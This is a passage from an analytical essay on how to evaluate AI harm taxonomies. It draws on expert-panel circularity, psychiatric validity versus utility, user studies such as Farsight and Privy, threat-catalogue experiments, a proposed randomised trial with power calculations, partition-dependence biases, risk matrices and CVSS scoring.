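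The weakest premise is that the experts' judgment is independent of the categories. Slattery and colleagues compiled the MIT categories from 74 documents, largely written by people who study AI risk. Of the 272 experts on the later panel, 231 had made at least three substantial contributions to the same field. If the experts recognise the categories, that is partly because people like them wrote the source documents. Slattery and Saeri also led both the compilation and the panel study.

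Copying can also look like agreement. Credo AI used the repository as a starting point for its own risk taxonomy, according to its head of AI, who is quoted on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page. A match between the two taxonomies would therefore be no evidence that either was right. The initiative also instructs AI assistants to use the survey for questions about which risks matter most, so some future frameworks may repeat the panel's view without citing it.

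The circularity is only partial. A team can misread the literature it compiles, and approval from people who know that literature is evidence that the team read it correctly. The ranking is less circular than the list, because the MIT taxonomy doesn't indicate which risks are worst. But experts in a Delphi study see one another's answers. This clears up misunderstandings, but it also makes their answers less independent, so agreement in the third round is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been in the first.

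Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

On the panel, 84 experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. If the correlation between their errors were ρ = 0.2, their average would be about as accurate as that of five independent experts, and adding a thousand similar experts would barely improve it. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, because nobody yet knows the right answers. But the formula suggests that an evaluator should look for different kinds of experts before adding more of the same kind.

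### What affected people can add

The panel judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people subject to AI decisions) most vulnerable to nearly every risk. But panelists needed professional experience or research to join, so affected people had no panel of their own. Of the 211 experts whose region the report gives, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

People who have suffered a harm often know things about it that experts don't. Robert Williams would surely have noticed that none of the labels on his wrongful arrest recorded his thirty hours in a cell. But people who were harmed are less able to identify causes. Someone refused a loan may not know that an algorithm was involved, let alone why it failed. So it makes sense to ask affected people what happened to them and how bad it was, and engineers what went wrong in the system.

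Experts have no special authority on who should be responsible for a harm. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of their panel's disagreement on this question to differences in values that more data would not settle. For example, one expert blamed users who provoke chatbots into producing toxic content, while another held developers responsible because they choose the training data and filters. A parent whose child saw the content has as much standing as either expert to say who is responsible.

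Consulting affected people works best before they see the taxonomy's categories. An evaluator could ask a group of benefit claimants, for example, which harms they have experienced or fear, and then try to fit their answers into the taxonomy. Showing them 24 headings first would encourage them to describe their experience in the experts' terms. However, the people who take part may not be typical, groups may want different things, and nobody can report first-hand experience of a disaster that hasn't happened.

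### Validity and utility

The argument's last premise is that categories experts agree on will help people make decisions. Psychiatrists have long faced this problem because they must treat patients using diagnoses whose scientific basis is uncertain. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) separates the question of whether a diagnosis is valid from the question of whether it is useful, which people often confuse.

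A diagnosis is *valid*, in their strict sense, if a natural boundary separates it from its neighbours, so that few patients fall in between. It is also valid if it rests on a clear biological difference, as Huntington's disease does on an abnormal gene. A diagnosis has *utility* if it gives nontrivial information about a patient's prognosis or likely response to treatment, or suggests testable ideas about causes. (This is broader than decision value, since a prognosis can be informative even if the treatment stays the same.)

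Kendell and Jablensky found little evidence that most psychiatric diagnoses are valid, but considered many of them invaluable. They treat validity as all or nothing, and utility as a matter of degree that depends on the user. Schizophrenia, for example, may be an indispensable concept for a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Other areas of medicine also have useful categories without natural boundaries. Blood pressure varies continuously, so doctors set the threshold for hypertension on practical grounds. A regulator could usefully define "high-risk" AI in the same way, even if no natural boundary separates it from other AI.

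Categories that are valid but not useful are rarer than the reverse. First and colleagues imagined a genetic subtype of a disorder that makes no difference to anyone's care, but they knew of no real example in psychiatry. The split of AI incidents by type of victim is similar, since its decision value is zero.

First and colleagues also think validity and utility overlap more than Kendell and Jablensky allow, because a diagnosis has traditionally been considered valid in one sense if it predicts how an illness will develop and respond to treatment. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* describes how the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler included the course of an illness and its response to treatment among the kinds of evidence that could validate a diagnosis. A harm category could be tested in a similar way, by checking whether its incidents tend to recur in the same way and whether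 the same safeguard prevents them. A positive result would be stronger evidence for the category than expert endorsements.

Experts can approve of a category that lacks evidence of validity. A working group revising DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, for its fourth edition surveyed 460 child psychiatrists about proposed changes and found that 80% used the diagnosis "identity disorder" for adolescents. The revisers still removed it from the manual's mental disorders because no research supported its validity. They may have been right, but the diagnosis's popularity with clinicians was a reason to find out whether it helped patients. First and colleagues report no formal attempt to measure the utility of the changes in that edition.

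The World Health Organization did more testing for ICD-11, the latest version of its international disease classification. Claudino, Pike and colleagues (2019), in *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11*, randomly assigned 2,288 clinicians to diagnose written cases with either the new guidelines or the old ones. Those using the new guidelines were more accurate on every disorder tested and rated their guidelines as more useful. The cases did not involve real patients, so accuracy here means only that clinicians chose the diagnosis each case was meant to illustrate.

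In *Clinical utility of ICD-11 diagnostic guidelines for high-burden mental disorders*, 339 clinicians used the guidelines with 1,806 real patients in 13 countries and rated them very positively. These ratings matter because clinicians who see no use in a classification are unlikely to apply it faithfully, which would make the health statistics based on it less reliable. But a clinician can like a guideline and still prescribe what they would have prescribed without it. According to the ICD-11 manual, as quoted in *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, field studies confirmed the guidelines' reliability, clinical utility and global applicability, but the quoted statement does not mention validity.

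### Harms with no track record

For a common harm such as fraud, incident records, victims' accounts and trials of safeguards should take precedence over expert judgment where they exist. None of these is available for an AI-designed pathogen or a system that escapes human control, so expert judgment is the best available standard for deciding whether each step towards the harm is plausible.

Expert judgment, like the causal models it relies on, is a better guide to what belongs on a checklist than to how much to spend on prevention. The panel's severity ratings differed most on risks without historical precedent, such as misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities. One expert doubted that current AI tools could form their own goals. A company that uses such ratings to set a budget should give the spread of opinion as much weight as the average.

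The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues point out that nobody estimated this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Even if the outcomes overlapped as much as possible, the joint probability could not be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. A reader who finds that too high has a reason to doubt the individual figures, although a $100 billion loss is enough to count as a catastrophe.

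Unlike most expert opinions about categories, these estimates can be checked, in September 2030. Before then, researchers could ask the same experts, along with experienced forecasters, to predict next year's incidents in each category, and give more weight to the estimates of unprecedented harms from those who predict well. People who are accurate about fraud may not be accurate about pandemics, but the panel has no other track record yet.

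## Experiments on people working with and without a list of harms

Szopinski and colleagues proposed a test in which only one of two groups gets the taxonomy. Comparing the groups could show whether anyone acts differently because of it, which expert approval can't show. Clinical psychologists have thought about this kind of comparison for decades, because they often give patients long tests before treatment and want to know whether the results help.

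### Designs from clinical psychology

In *The Treatment Utility of Assessment: A Functional Approach to Evaluating Assessment Quality*, Hayes, Nelson and Jarrett (1987) gave the name "treatment utility" to an assessment's effect on treatment outcomes. They considered it the essential requirement for any method of clinical assessment. The equivalent for a harm taxonomy is that using it leads to better outcomes, the highest level on the ladder of effects.

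*When and How Assessment Matters*, a review by Kamphuis, Noordhof and Hopwood (2021), describes several ways to study treatment utility. In an *obtained differences* study, researchers look back at patients who differed in some characteristic and compare their outcomes. In a *manipulated assessment* study, they randomly assign patients to different assessments. In a study of *manipulated use of assessment*, every patient takes the same assessment, but the researchers vary which results the therapists see.

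Each design could work for AI harms, though the retrospective one is the weakest. Companies that use a taxonomy may have fewer incidents because careful companies are more likely to adopt one. Randomly giving some teams a taxonomy removes that problem, but those teams may also spend more time thinking about harm, and the extra time could help more than the categories. In a third design, analysts could label every incident and show the labels to only half of the people who decide how to respond. Any difference in their decisions would then come from the information in the labels. This design doesn't suit a checklist, which is mainly meant to make its users think.

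The extra attention can affect results considerably. Kamphuis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies in which psychologists discussed test results with their patients. The assessment itself improved treatment outcomes by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

### When an assessment makes no difference

Lima, Stanley and colleagues (2005), in *The Incremental Validity of the MMPI-2*, studied the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire about personality and mental health. They randomly divided patients into two groups and showed the results to the therapists of only one group. (They called this manipulated assessment, although withholding results is closer to manipulated use.) Giving therapists the results did not improve any of the four outcomes: severity of illness, ratings of improvement, number of sessions attended and dropping out early.

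The questionnaire may still contain useful information. Kamphuis and colleagues point out that therapists already had extensive records and other test results, so the questionnaire could help only when its results suggested something new. Even then, therapists could usually only switch from one proven treatment to another that worked about equally well. It was also unclear whether therapists had changed any treatment plans, and if they had not, a difference in outcomes would have been surprising.

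Project MATCH, the largest attempt to match patients with alcohol problems to the right treatment, tested 16 predictions about which patients would do best with which of three treatments. It found no support for 15 of them, probably again because the treatments were too similar. All three worked about equally well, so even perfect labels would have done little to help choose among them.

In a 1992 experiment, Schulte and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people with a specific phobia to a standard treatment, a treatment based on an analysis of their own behaviour, or a treatment based on the analysis of *another patient*. The standard treatment worked best. The two tailored treatments did equally well, so there was no sign that having the right analysis helped. Kamphuis and colleagues think the study had almost no chance of showing a benefit, because all the patients had the same well-understood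 disorder and a highly effective treatment already existed. The unusual control group was still a good idea, because comparing tailored treatment only with standard treatment would not have separated the effect of the analysis's content from the effect of departing from the standard treatment.

These studies suggest that a fair test of a harm taxonomy needs cases that call for different mitigations, participants who are free to choose between them, and a check of whether participants used the categories. A null result from an experiment without these features would be weak evidence against the taxonomy.

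### The Farsight experiment

The most informative AI experiment to include an existing harm taxonomy used it as the baseline for testing a new tool. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes software for people who build AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. The software uses the prompt to find news about related events in the AI Incident Database. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses of the application, the people it could affect and the harms it could cause. Users can edit these suggestions in an interactive tree. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

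For comparison, the researchers combined two existing resources into an "Envisioning Guide". One was Microsoft's harm modelling practice, in which a designer describes a technology's purpose and uses, considers the people it affects and then assesses the potential for harm. The other was the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, which has 20 categories of harm under five themes. Participants received both in one online document and could click on a category to read its definition.

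The 42 participants all worked at Google, in roles that ranged from software engineer to linguist. Each first had up to ten minutes to list harms that a tool for summarising emails might cause. The researchers then gave each person one of the three aids (14 people per aid) and up to 25 minutes to list possible harms of software for detecting toxic text. Finally, the participants listed possible harms of a tool for summarising articles, this time without the aid. Because the first and last tasks were similar, comparing their results could show whether people had learned to anticipate harms on their own.

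On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. Three of the guide users did noticeably worse in the last task, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the guide may have tired them out.

A smaller comparison counted the harms people listed while using an aid. Twenty-eight of the participants went on to use a second aid to list harms of a mathematics tutor, so each had used the guide and one version of Farsight. They listed about four more harms with Farsight or Farsight Lite than with the guide. Part of this gain came from the software, because the lists included language model suggestions that participants had chosen to keep.

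Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the quality of the harms without knowing which aid people had used. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. The average scores did not change significantly after people used any of the aids, so those who had used Farsight listed more harms of about the same rated quality.

The ratings were very noisy, however. Pairs of raters had an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which is barely better than chance. One participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters gave this a 1, a 3 and a 4 for severity. Averaging three scores helps only a little. If kappa is treated as a measure of one rater's reliability, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three severity ratings a reliability of

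3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

on a scale where 1 is perfect. A real improvement in severity could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What Farsight leaves open about the taxonomy

The result for the guide cannot show whether Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy works on its own, because everyone who received the taxonomy also received Microsoft's procedure. If the categories helped and the procedure was exhausting, the two effects could have cancelled out. Wang and colleagues state that they did not intend to study the causal effect of either resource.

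There was also no group that worked without an aid throughout. Such a group might have improved with practice or done worse through boredom, so it is unclear what change to expect if the guide had no effect. The sample of 14 people was small. The effect size reported for Farsight implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2 harms. If the same was true of the guide, the 95% interval for its average effect would run from roughly 1.3 fewer harms to 1.0 more.

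The guide did seem to affect how people thought, in ways that a count of harms doesn't measure. Many of its users described the taxonomy as a "mental checklist" that gave them words for harms, and some began to think more about under-represented groups. The guide was slightly better than Farsight Lite at getting users to consider high-stakes uses and people affected indirectly.

Counting the harms people name is also a poor measure of how their decisions change, since someone may name three extra harms and still build the same product. Some participants who saw Farsight's suggestions proposed mitigations without being asked, such as human review of the toxicity software's decisions and an appeals process for people whose posts it removed. One said they would reconsider whether to continue with the product. But Wang and colleagues did not compare the mitigations people chose after using different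 aids, and Farsight offered no help with choosing them. One participant felt anxious after learning about misuses they could do little to stop.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring decisions. They asked 24 people who worked on AI products, none of them privacy experts, to assess one of two imaginary products: an assistant that summarises online meetings, or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. Each participant picked three of the twelve AI privacy risks in a taxonomy and proposed ways to mitigate them. Half used a written worksheet, and the rest used a version in which a language model generated examples of risks and questions about possible mitigations.

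Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. On a six-point scale, the plans made with the language model averaged 4.37 for addressing the identified risks, compared with 3.35 for the worksheet plans. The experts also rated the language-model plans as more practical (4.42 against 3.42) and better tailored to the product.

This is good evidence that the help people get while using a taxonomy affects the mitigations they propose. But both groups had the same taxonomy, so the comparison doesn't show what the taxonomy contributed. The worksheet group's score shows that a suitable taxonomy and step-by-step instructions were not enough to produce good plans, since 3 on the scale meant "slightly disagree" that a plan was effective and 4 meant "slightly agree". People with no taxonomy might have done even worse.

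The participants' ratings did not reflect the difference between the two versions. They scored both at about 76 out of 100 for usability, and their ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly. They also rated their own strategies as effective for 78% of the risks, a more favorable assessment than the experts gave. It is therefore risky to rely on users' opinions to judge whether a list of harms improves their work.

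Several recent studies rely on opinions or ease of use. For *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), 30 designers, recruited because they already worked with AI, watched videos about a toolkit that included cards pairing values with harms. They rated it highly. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes a more careful comparison, in which participants classified the same five workplace risks with three taxonomies, including the MIT one. They saw the taxonomies in random order and under neutral names, and could answer "no good fit". This design is useful for finding out which categories fit and which are easiest to use, but participants did not choose a mitigation.

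Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, gave 29 practitioners stories about harms that AI systems like their own might cause. Some stories were deliberately vivid and surprising, such as one in which an algorithm neglects an office lift because only one disabled employee uses it. Practitioners who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm.

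Stories also broadened people's thinking about healthcare AI in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025). The researchers sorted participants' answers into 17 of Shelby and colleagues' types of harm and measured how evenly they were spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. Entropy was 2.33 for people who had no story, 2.93 for those who only read one and 3.70 for those who also discussed it. These figures are equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types. In the group without a story, 79% of the answers concerned health, loss of services or privacy.

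This experiment used the taxonomy only to measure the effect of the stories. Using it as both the treatment and the measure would be circular, because people who have just read a list of 17 harms can score well by repeating its headings, whether or not they understand how their own product might hurt anyone. An experiment that tests a taxonomy therefore needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the taxonomy's categories.

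Outside the laboratory, people may not even open the list. Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues observed meetings at a technology organisation that had written templates for assessing AI risks. Data scientists there mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. This evidence comes from a single organisation, but it suggests that a taxonomy could help everyone who uses it in an experiment and still change few decisions in a company.

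### Threat catalogues in air traffic management

Researchers in software security have given some people a threat catalogue, withheld it from others and judged the quality of the safeguards each group selected. The AI experiments have not made this comparison. A threat catalogue resembles a harm taxonomy, but usually also lists security controls, which are safeguards against the threats.

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with air traffic management professionals. People without security expertise used a catalogue, while security experts applied the same risk assessment method without one. The two groups identified threats and controls of the same quality. If that result holds generally, a good catalogue could partly make up for a shortage of specialists.

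Non-experts mainly worried about navigating the catalogue, and found a large, general one the hardest. Experts valued it as a common vocabulary and as a checklist to make sure they had forgotten nothing. A harm taxonomy may likewise help novices find risks and experts check for gaps, so an experiment on only one group could miss its value to the other.

A 2023 follow-up, probably based on the same professionals, reached weaker conclusions. It describes 15 people who spent two days assessing a plan to run airport control towers remotely. Five people with security knowledge worked without a catalogue, while four with security knowledge and six without it had one. Some of these ten used catalogues specific to air traffic, with 32 threats in 155 pages. The rest used a general German catalogue, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. Independent specialists graded the results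 from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

This time the comparison between non-experts with catalogues and experts without them was inconclusive. The researchers found no significant difference, but they also could not show that any gap was smaller than 0.7 points. With six people in one group and five in the other, they could have missed a large gap. The earlier claim that non-experts matched experts is therefore better treated as a promising possibility.

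In the follow-up, people who already knew about security did identify better threats (p = 0.02) and better controls (p = 0.03) with a catalogue than similar people without one. In groups of four and five, p-values that low mean that nearly everyone with a catalogue outscored nearly everyone without one. But much of the difference could be due to a couple of the stronger analysts happening to be in the catalogue group. The graders also agreed only moderately with one another.

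Eighteen master's students did the same task in pairs, with either the specific catalogue or the general one. They considered the specific catalogue more useful, but the graders' marks for their work did not differ significantly between the two catalogues, which is another reason to distrust users' opinions.

These experiments are small, and air traffic is an unusual field, but they are the best direct evidence that a list of dangers can improve the safeguards people select. They may not predict the effect of an AI harm taxonomy very well, because most harm taxonomies don't link harms to controls. Users of the specific catalogue could look up a threat and follow a link to suitable controls, which one of them described as a mechanical task. A catalogue also doesn't always help. In a 2015 experiment by Yskout and colleagues, software designers with limited security expertise did not produce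 more secure designs when given a set of standard security solutions.

### A trial for an AI harm taxonomy

A trial of an AI harm taxonomy could combine the best features of these experiments. Researchers would recruit people who make decisions about AI products, such as product managers and compliance staff, and show them descriptions of real incidents. For each incident, participants would choose only one mitigation from a menu, so that they would have to set priorities.

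One case could describe the arrest of Robert Williams, with the names changed and only the details that appeared in early news reports. The responses participants choose from might include retraining the facial-recognition software and requiring independent evidence before an arrest. Specialists who had read the court documents would decide in advance which choices were good. Other cases would need different answers.

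The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three arms:

- **No list.** Participants get the case and the menu, with as much time as everyone else.
- **Taxonomy.** They also get the harm taxonomy, with its definitions.
- **Scrambled list.** They get the same harms and definitions, randomly shuffled between groups.

Comparing the scrambled list with no list would show whether reading about many kinds of harm improves decisions. Comparing the taxonomy with the scrambled list would show whether its grouping adds anything. Arbitrary groups can affect choices too, so the researchers should use several different shuffles. If the scrambled list kept the taxonomy's headings, participants would soon notice environmental damage under a heading about privacy, so both lists should call their groups A, B, C and so on. The trial would then not test the effect of the group names.

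If the taxonomy is mainly used to label incidents, an experiment closer to Schulte and colleagues' would be better. Some participants would see the correct labels for a case, and others would see labels from another case. A third group with no labels would still be essential. Wrong labels can mislead people, so participants with correct labels could do better than those with wrong labels without doing better than those with none.

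Each participant should be in only one arm, because people who have seen the list may remember it when they work without it. Farsight's users, for example, named more harms even after they had stopped using it. The researchers should record whether people opened the list, but include everyone in the results. Leaving out those who ignored it would exaggerate its benefit to an organisation where many people will ignore it too.

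The trial would have to be much larger than the ones so far. Suppose 50% of people without a list make a good choice and the taxonomy raises this to 65%. The number of people needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, which researchers call 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.65, n is about 170. Groups of 14, as in the Farsight experiment, would detect the same improvement only about one time in eight.

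| What the trial must detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| A rise from 50% to 65%, in one comparison | 170 |
| The same rise, with a stricter threshold because there are three comparisons | 225 |
| A rise from 58% to 65%, in one comparison | 755 |

The last row matters if the scrambled list also helps. If the scrambled list raises the share of good choices to 58% and the taxonomy raises it to 65%, showing that the grouping makes a difference takes more than four times as many people as showing that the taxonomy is better than no list. The smaller trial is enough for a company deciding whether to hand out the list, but choosing between two ways of grouping the same harms requires the larger one.

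Giving each person several cases would reduce the numbers. If everyone judges five cases and the correlation between one person's results on different cases is 0.2, the 170 falls to

170 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 ≈ 61 people per arm

Mistakes in the answer key would further increase the number of participants needed. If the specialists wrongly classified one choice in ten, a true rise from 50% to 65% would appear as a rise from 50% to 62%, and the trial would need about 265 people per arm with one case each. Because Farsight's raters disagreed so much, the specialists should judge the cases independently before the trial starts, and the researchers should drop any cases on which the specialists can't agree.

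These experiments are not prohibitively expensive. Lee and colleagues paid each participant $150 for a 90-minute session, so payments for three arms of 170 people would total $76,500 at the same rate. A large company could also run a version with its own product teams and check six months later which mitigations they had built. Because colleagues would share the list, the company would have to randomise whole teams, which would require more people. The results would show whether teams still made better choices when they had deadlines and budgets to meet.

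## Why a changed decision may not be a better one

Suppose a trial finds that people with a harm taxonomy choose different mitigations from people without one. They may have chosen differently without learning anything new about the cases, because people respond to how many categories a list has and where its boundaries fall, even when the boundaries are arbitrary. Psychologists have collected evidence of this effect since the 1970s, and it is the main objection to judging taxonomies by whether they change decisions.

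### Missing branches

Engineers use fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail, to estimate where failures will come from. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, which first appeared in 1978, tested whether people notice what such a diagram leaves out. They asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start belonged to each branch of a tree: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Other groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches, so the missing causes belonged under "all other problems".

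| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | – |
| No starting system, ignition or vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| No battery, fuel system or other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds the full-tree group's estimates for the missing branches to the 7.8% that group gave "all other problems". In the second row, "all other problems" should have gained 39 percentage points but gained only 6, because people gave the rest to the branches they could still see. These people were mostly students, but experienced mechanics made the same mistake, giving "all other problems" only about half of what it should have received.

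These results suggest that people are quite likely to overlook a harm that has no category in a taxonomy, and that an "other" box does little to prevent this.

But the same results can support longer lists. Someone who had forgotten about the ignition may make a better decision after seeing it on the tree. So it matters why people neglect missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of unlisted causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). If the problem is availability, a longer list supplies useful information, but if it is credibility, people may trust a bad list as much as a good one.

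Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches. This is hard to explain by saying that the tree reminded people of causes, because both versions listed the same causes.

### Splitting a category

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed an explanation that covers both findings. People who have to divide 100% among several categories start by giving each an equal share, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Their answers therefore depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. A simple version of the idea is

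judged share = λ · (k/n) + (1 − λ) · p

where n is the number of categories on the list, k is the number that make up the event in question, p is what the person would say if the list had no influence, and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares.

Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, describe several tests, including one in which members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise this kind of estimation professionally, judged how likely the society's membership in five years was to fall in each of five ranges. For half of them, "more than 1,000 members" was a single range. For the other half, four of the five ranges were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

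In another test, business students estimated where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. The last digit of each student's phone number determined which set of ranges went with which index, so the students could see that the ranges gave no information about the answer.

| What people judged | Share when it was fewer categories | Share when it was more categories | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
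| Society has over 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1 |

The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answers were exactly what equal shares would give. They knew more about the NASDAQ, and the list influenced them half as much. (These values of λ come from medians, so they are only rough.)

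Fox and Clemen also tested whether the effect came only from reminding people of the possibilities. They asked for the probability that a school other than Wharton would top the next business-school ranking. The probability people gave rose when each rival had its own category, but not when Chicago, Harvard and other rivals were named within a single category. The increase therefore came from the number of categories, and apparently not from the reminder.

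A large replication found the bias again, but it was generally smaller. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reviews the study, in which Ding and Feldman repeated four related experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans. Of eleven effects, seven were in the original direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. The early figures are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in other settings.

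### Splitting a budget

Categories affect how people divide money as well as how they judge probabilities. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an experiment in which executive business students divided an imaginary company's capital. The company had three divisions: Home Care with three regional units, Beauty Care with two, and Health Care with one. Although the company and its prospects were the same for everyone, Health Care received a median of 33% from students who divided the money among the three divisions and 20% from those who divided it among the six units.

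Telling people that the categories are arbitrary doesn't remove the effect. In another experiment, participants divided financial aid among students from families in different income ranges. They were told that the ranges were arbitrary and that they could give any of them 0% or 100%. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when they were split across five of the six ranges, and 48% when they were grouped into one. Participants had a clear principle, since the poorest range always got the most, but changing the ranges still halved these families' share.

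Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Conglomerates tend to invest too little in strong divisions and too much in weak ones, compared with independent firms in the same industries. Economists have usually blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and division managers. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that the pattern reflects a more general bias towards equal shares. Both explanations could be true, and company accounts alone are unlikely to separate their effects.

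Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with an AI harm taxonomy, but we can use the formula to predict the result. The MIT repository has seven domains, so a funder who gave each domain an equal share would spend 14% on privacy and security and 14% on socioeconomic and environmental harm. If the funder divided the budget equally among the 24 subdomains instead, privacy and security would get 8% (2 of 24) and socioeconomic and environmental harm 25% (6 of 24). A real funder would have opinions about these risks, so the shift would be smaller. With λ = 0.5 it would be half as large, but about 5 percentage points of the budget would still move to socioeconomic and environmental harm because of how the MIT team divided the domains into subdomains.

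Whether such a shift makes things better or worse depends on luck. Suppose an organisation divides its budget between fraud and privacy. Spending a share x of the budget on fraud averts 30√x units of harm, and spending it on privacy averts 10√x, so each extra dollar spent on either one averts less harm than the one before. The organisation averts the most harm by spending 90% on fraud and 10% on privacy.

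| How the organisation divides the budget | Fraud's share | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 90% | 31.6 |
| Equally between fraud and privacy | 50% | 28.3 |
| Equally, after someone splits privacy in two | 33% | 25.5 |
| Equally, after someone splits fraud in two | 67% | 30.3 |

Neither split gives the organisation any information about fraud or privacy. But an evaluator who compared only the last list with the two-category one would find that finer categories changed the budget and averted more harm, and might wrongly conclude that the taxonomy had informed the choice. The scrambled lists in the trial proposed earlier would help researchers catch some of these errors, but to catch the rest they would also have to vary the number of groups.

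The objection is strongest when people know little and must spread a fixed amount over a whole list, which is roughly the position of a regulator or funder who is new to AI. It is weaker when someone chooses a response to a single incident, because nothing has to be shared out. Knowledge also reduces the bias. In a laboratory task, people who had more opportunity to learn how often different shapes appeared showed much less of it, but still some. With little extra effort, a team can guard against the bias by having half its members work with the domains and the other half with the subdomains, then discussing any large differences before setting the budget.

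### Risk matrices

Many organisations turn categories into priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different hazards can fall in the same cell.

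A more serious problem arises when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox showed that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, a two-by-two grid might count probabilities above 50% and damage above 50 units as high. It rates a hazard high if both are high, low if neither is, and medium otherwise. An organisation might use this grid for hazards whose probability (in per cent) and damage (in units) always add up to 75.

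| Hazard | Probability | Damage | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |
| B | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| C | 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |

Under this rule, every hazard rated low has an expected harm of at least 12.5 units, and every hazard rated medium has at most 12.5. Someone who dealt with medium hazards before low ones would get the order wrong every time, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

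AI harms may well follow this pattern. Wrong answers from chatbots are common and usually do little harm, while an AI-designed pathogen would be rare and extremely destructive. More precise annotation wouldn't help, because every hazard in the table is already in its correct cell. The organisation loses the information when it reduces two numbers to one of four cells.

Cox's results describe someone who follows the ratings exactly. Real users can apply common sense, but they can also misread the grid. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* reports a study in which members of the public compared risks using a redesigned matrix, with cells that get bigger as the risk increases. The UK government used a matrix of this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. The redesign helped, but participants still answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly.

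### Severity scores in software security

Software security researchers have done more than AI researchers to measure what happens when organisations act on categories. Tens of thousands of software flaws are published every year, far more than most organisations can fix promptly, so security teams must choose which to fix first. Many rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an analyst answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine and how much control a successful attack would give. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, with bands from low to critical.

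CVSS scores are less consistent than their formula would lead you to expect. Wunder and colleagues (2024) studied 196 CVSS users and found that they disagreed about common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings.

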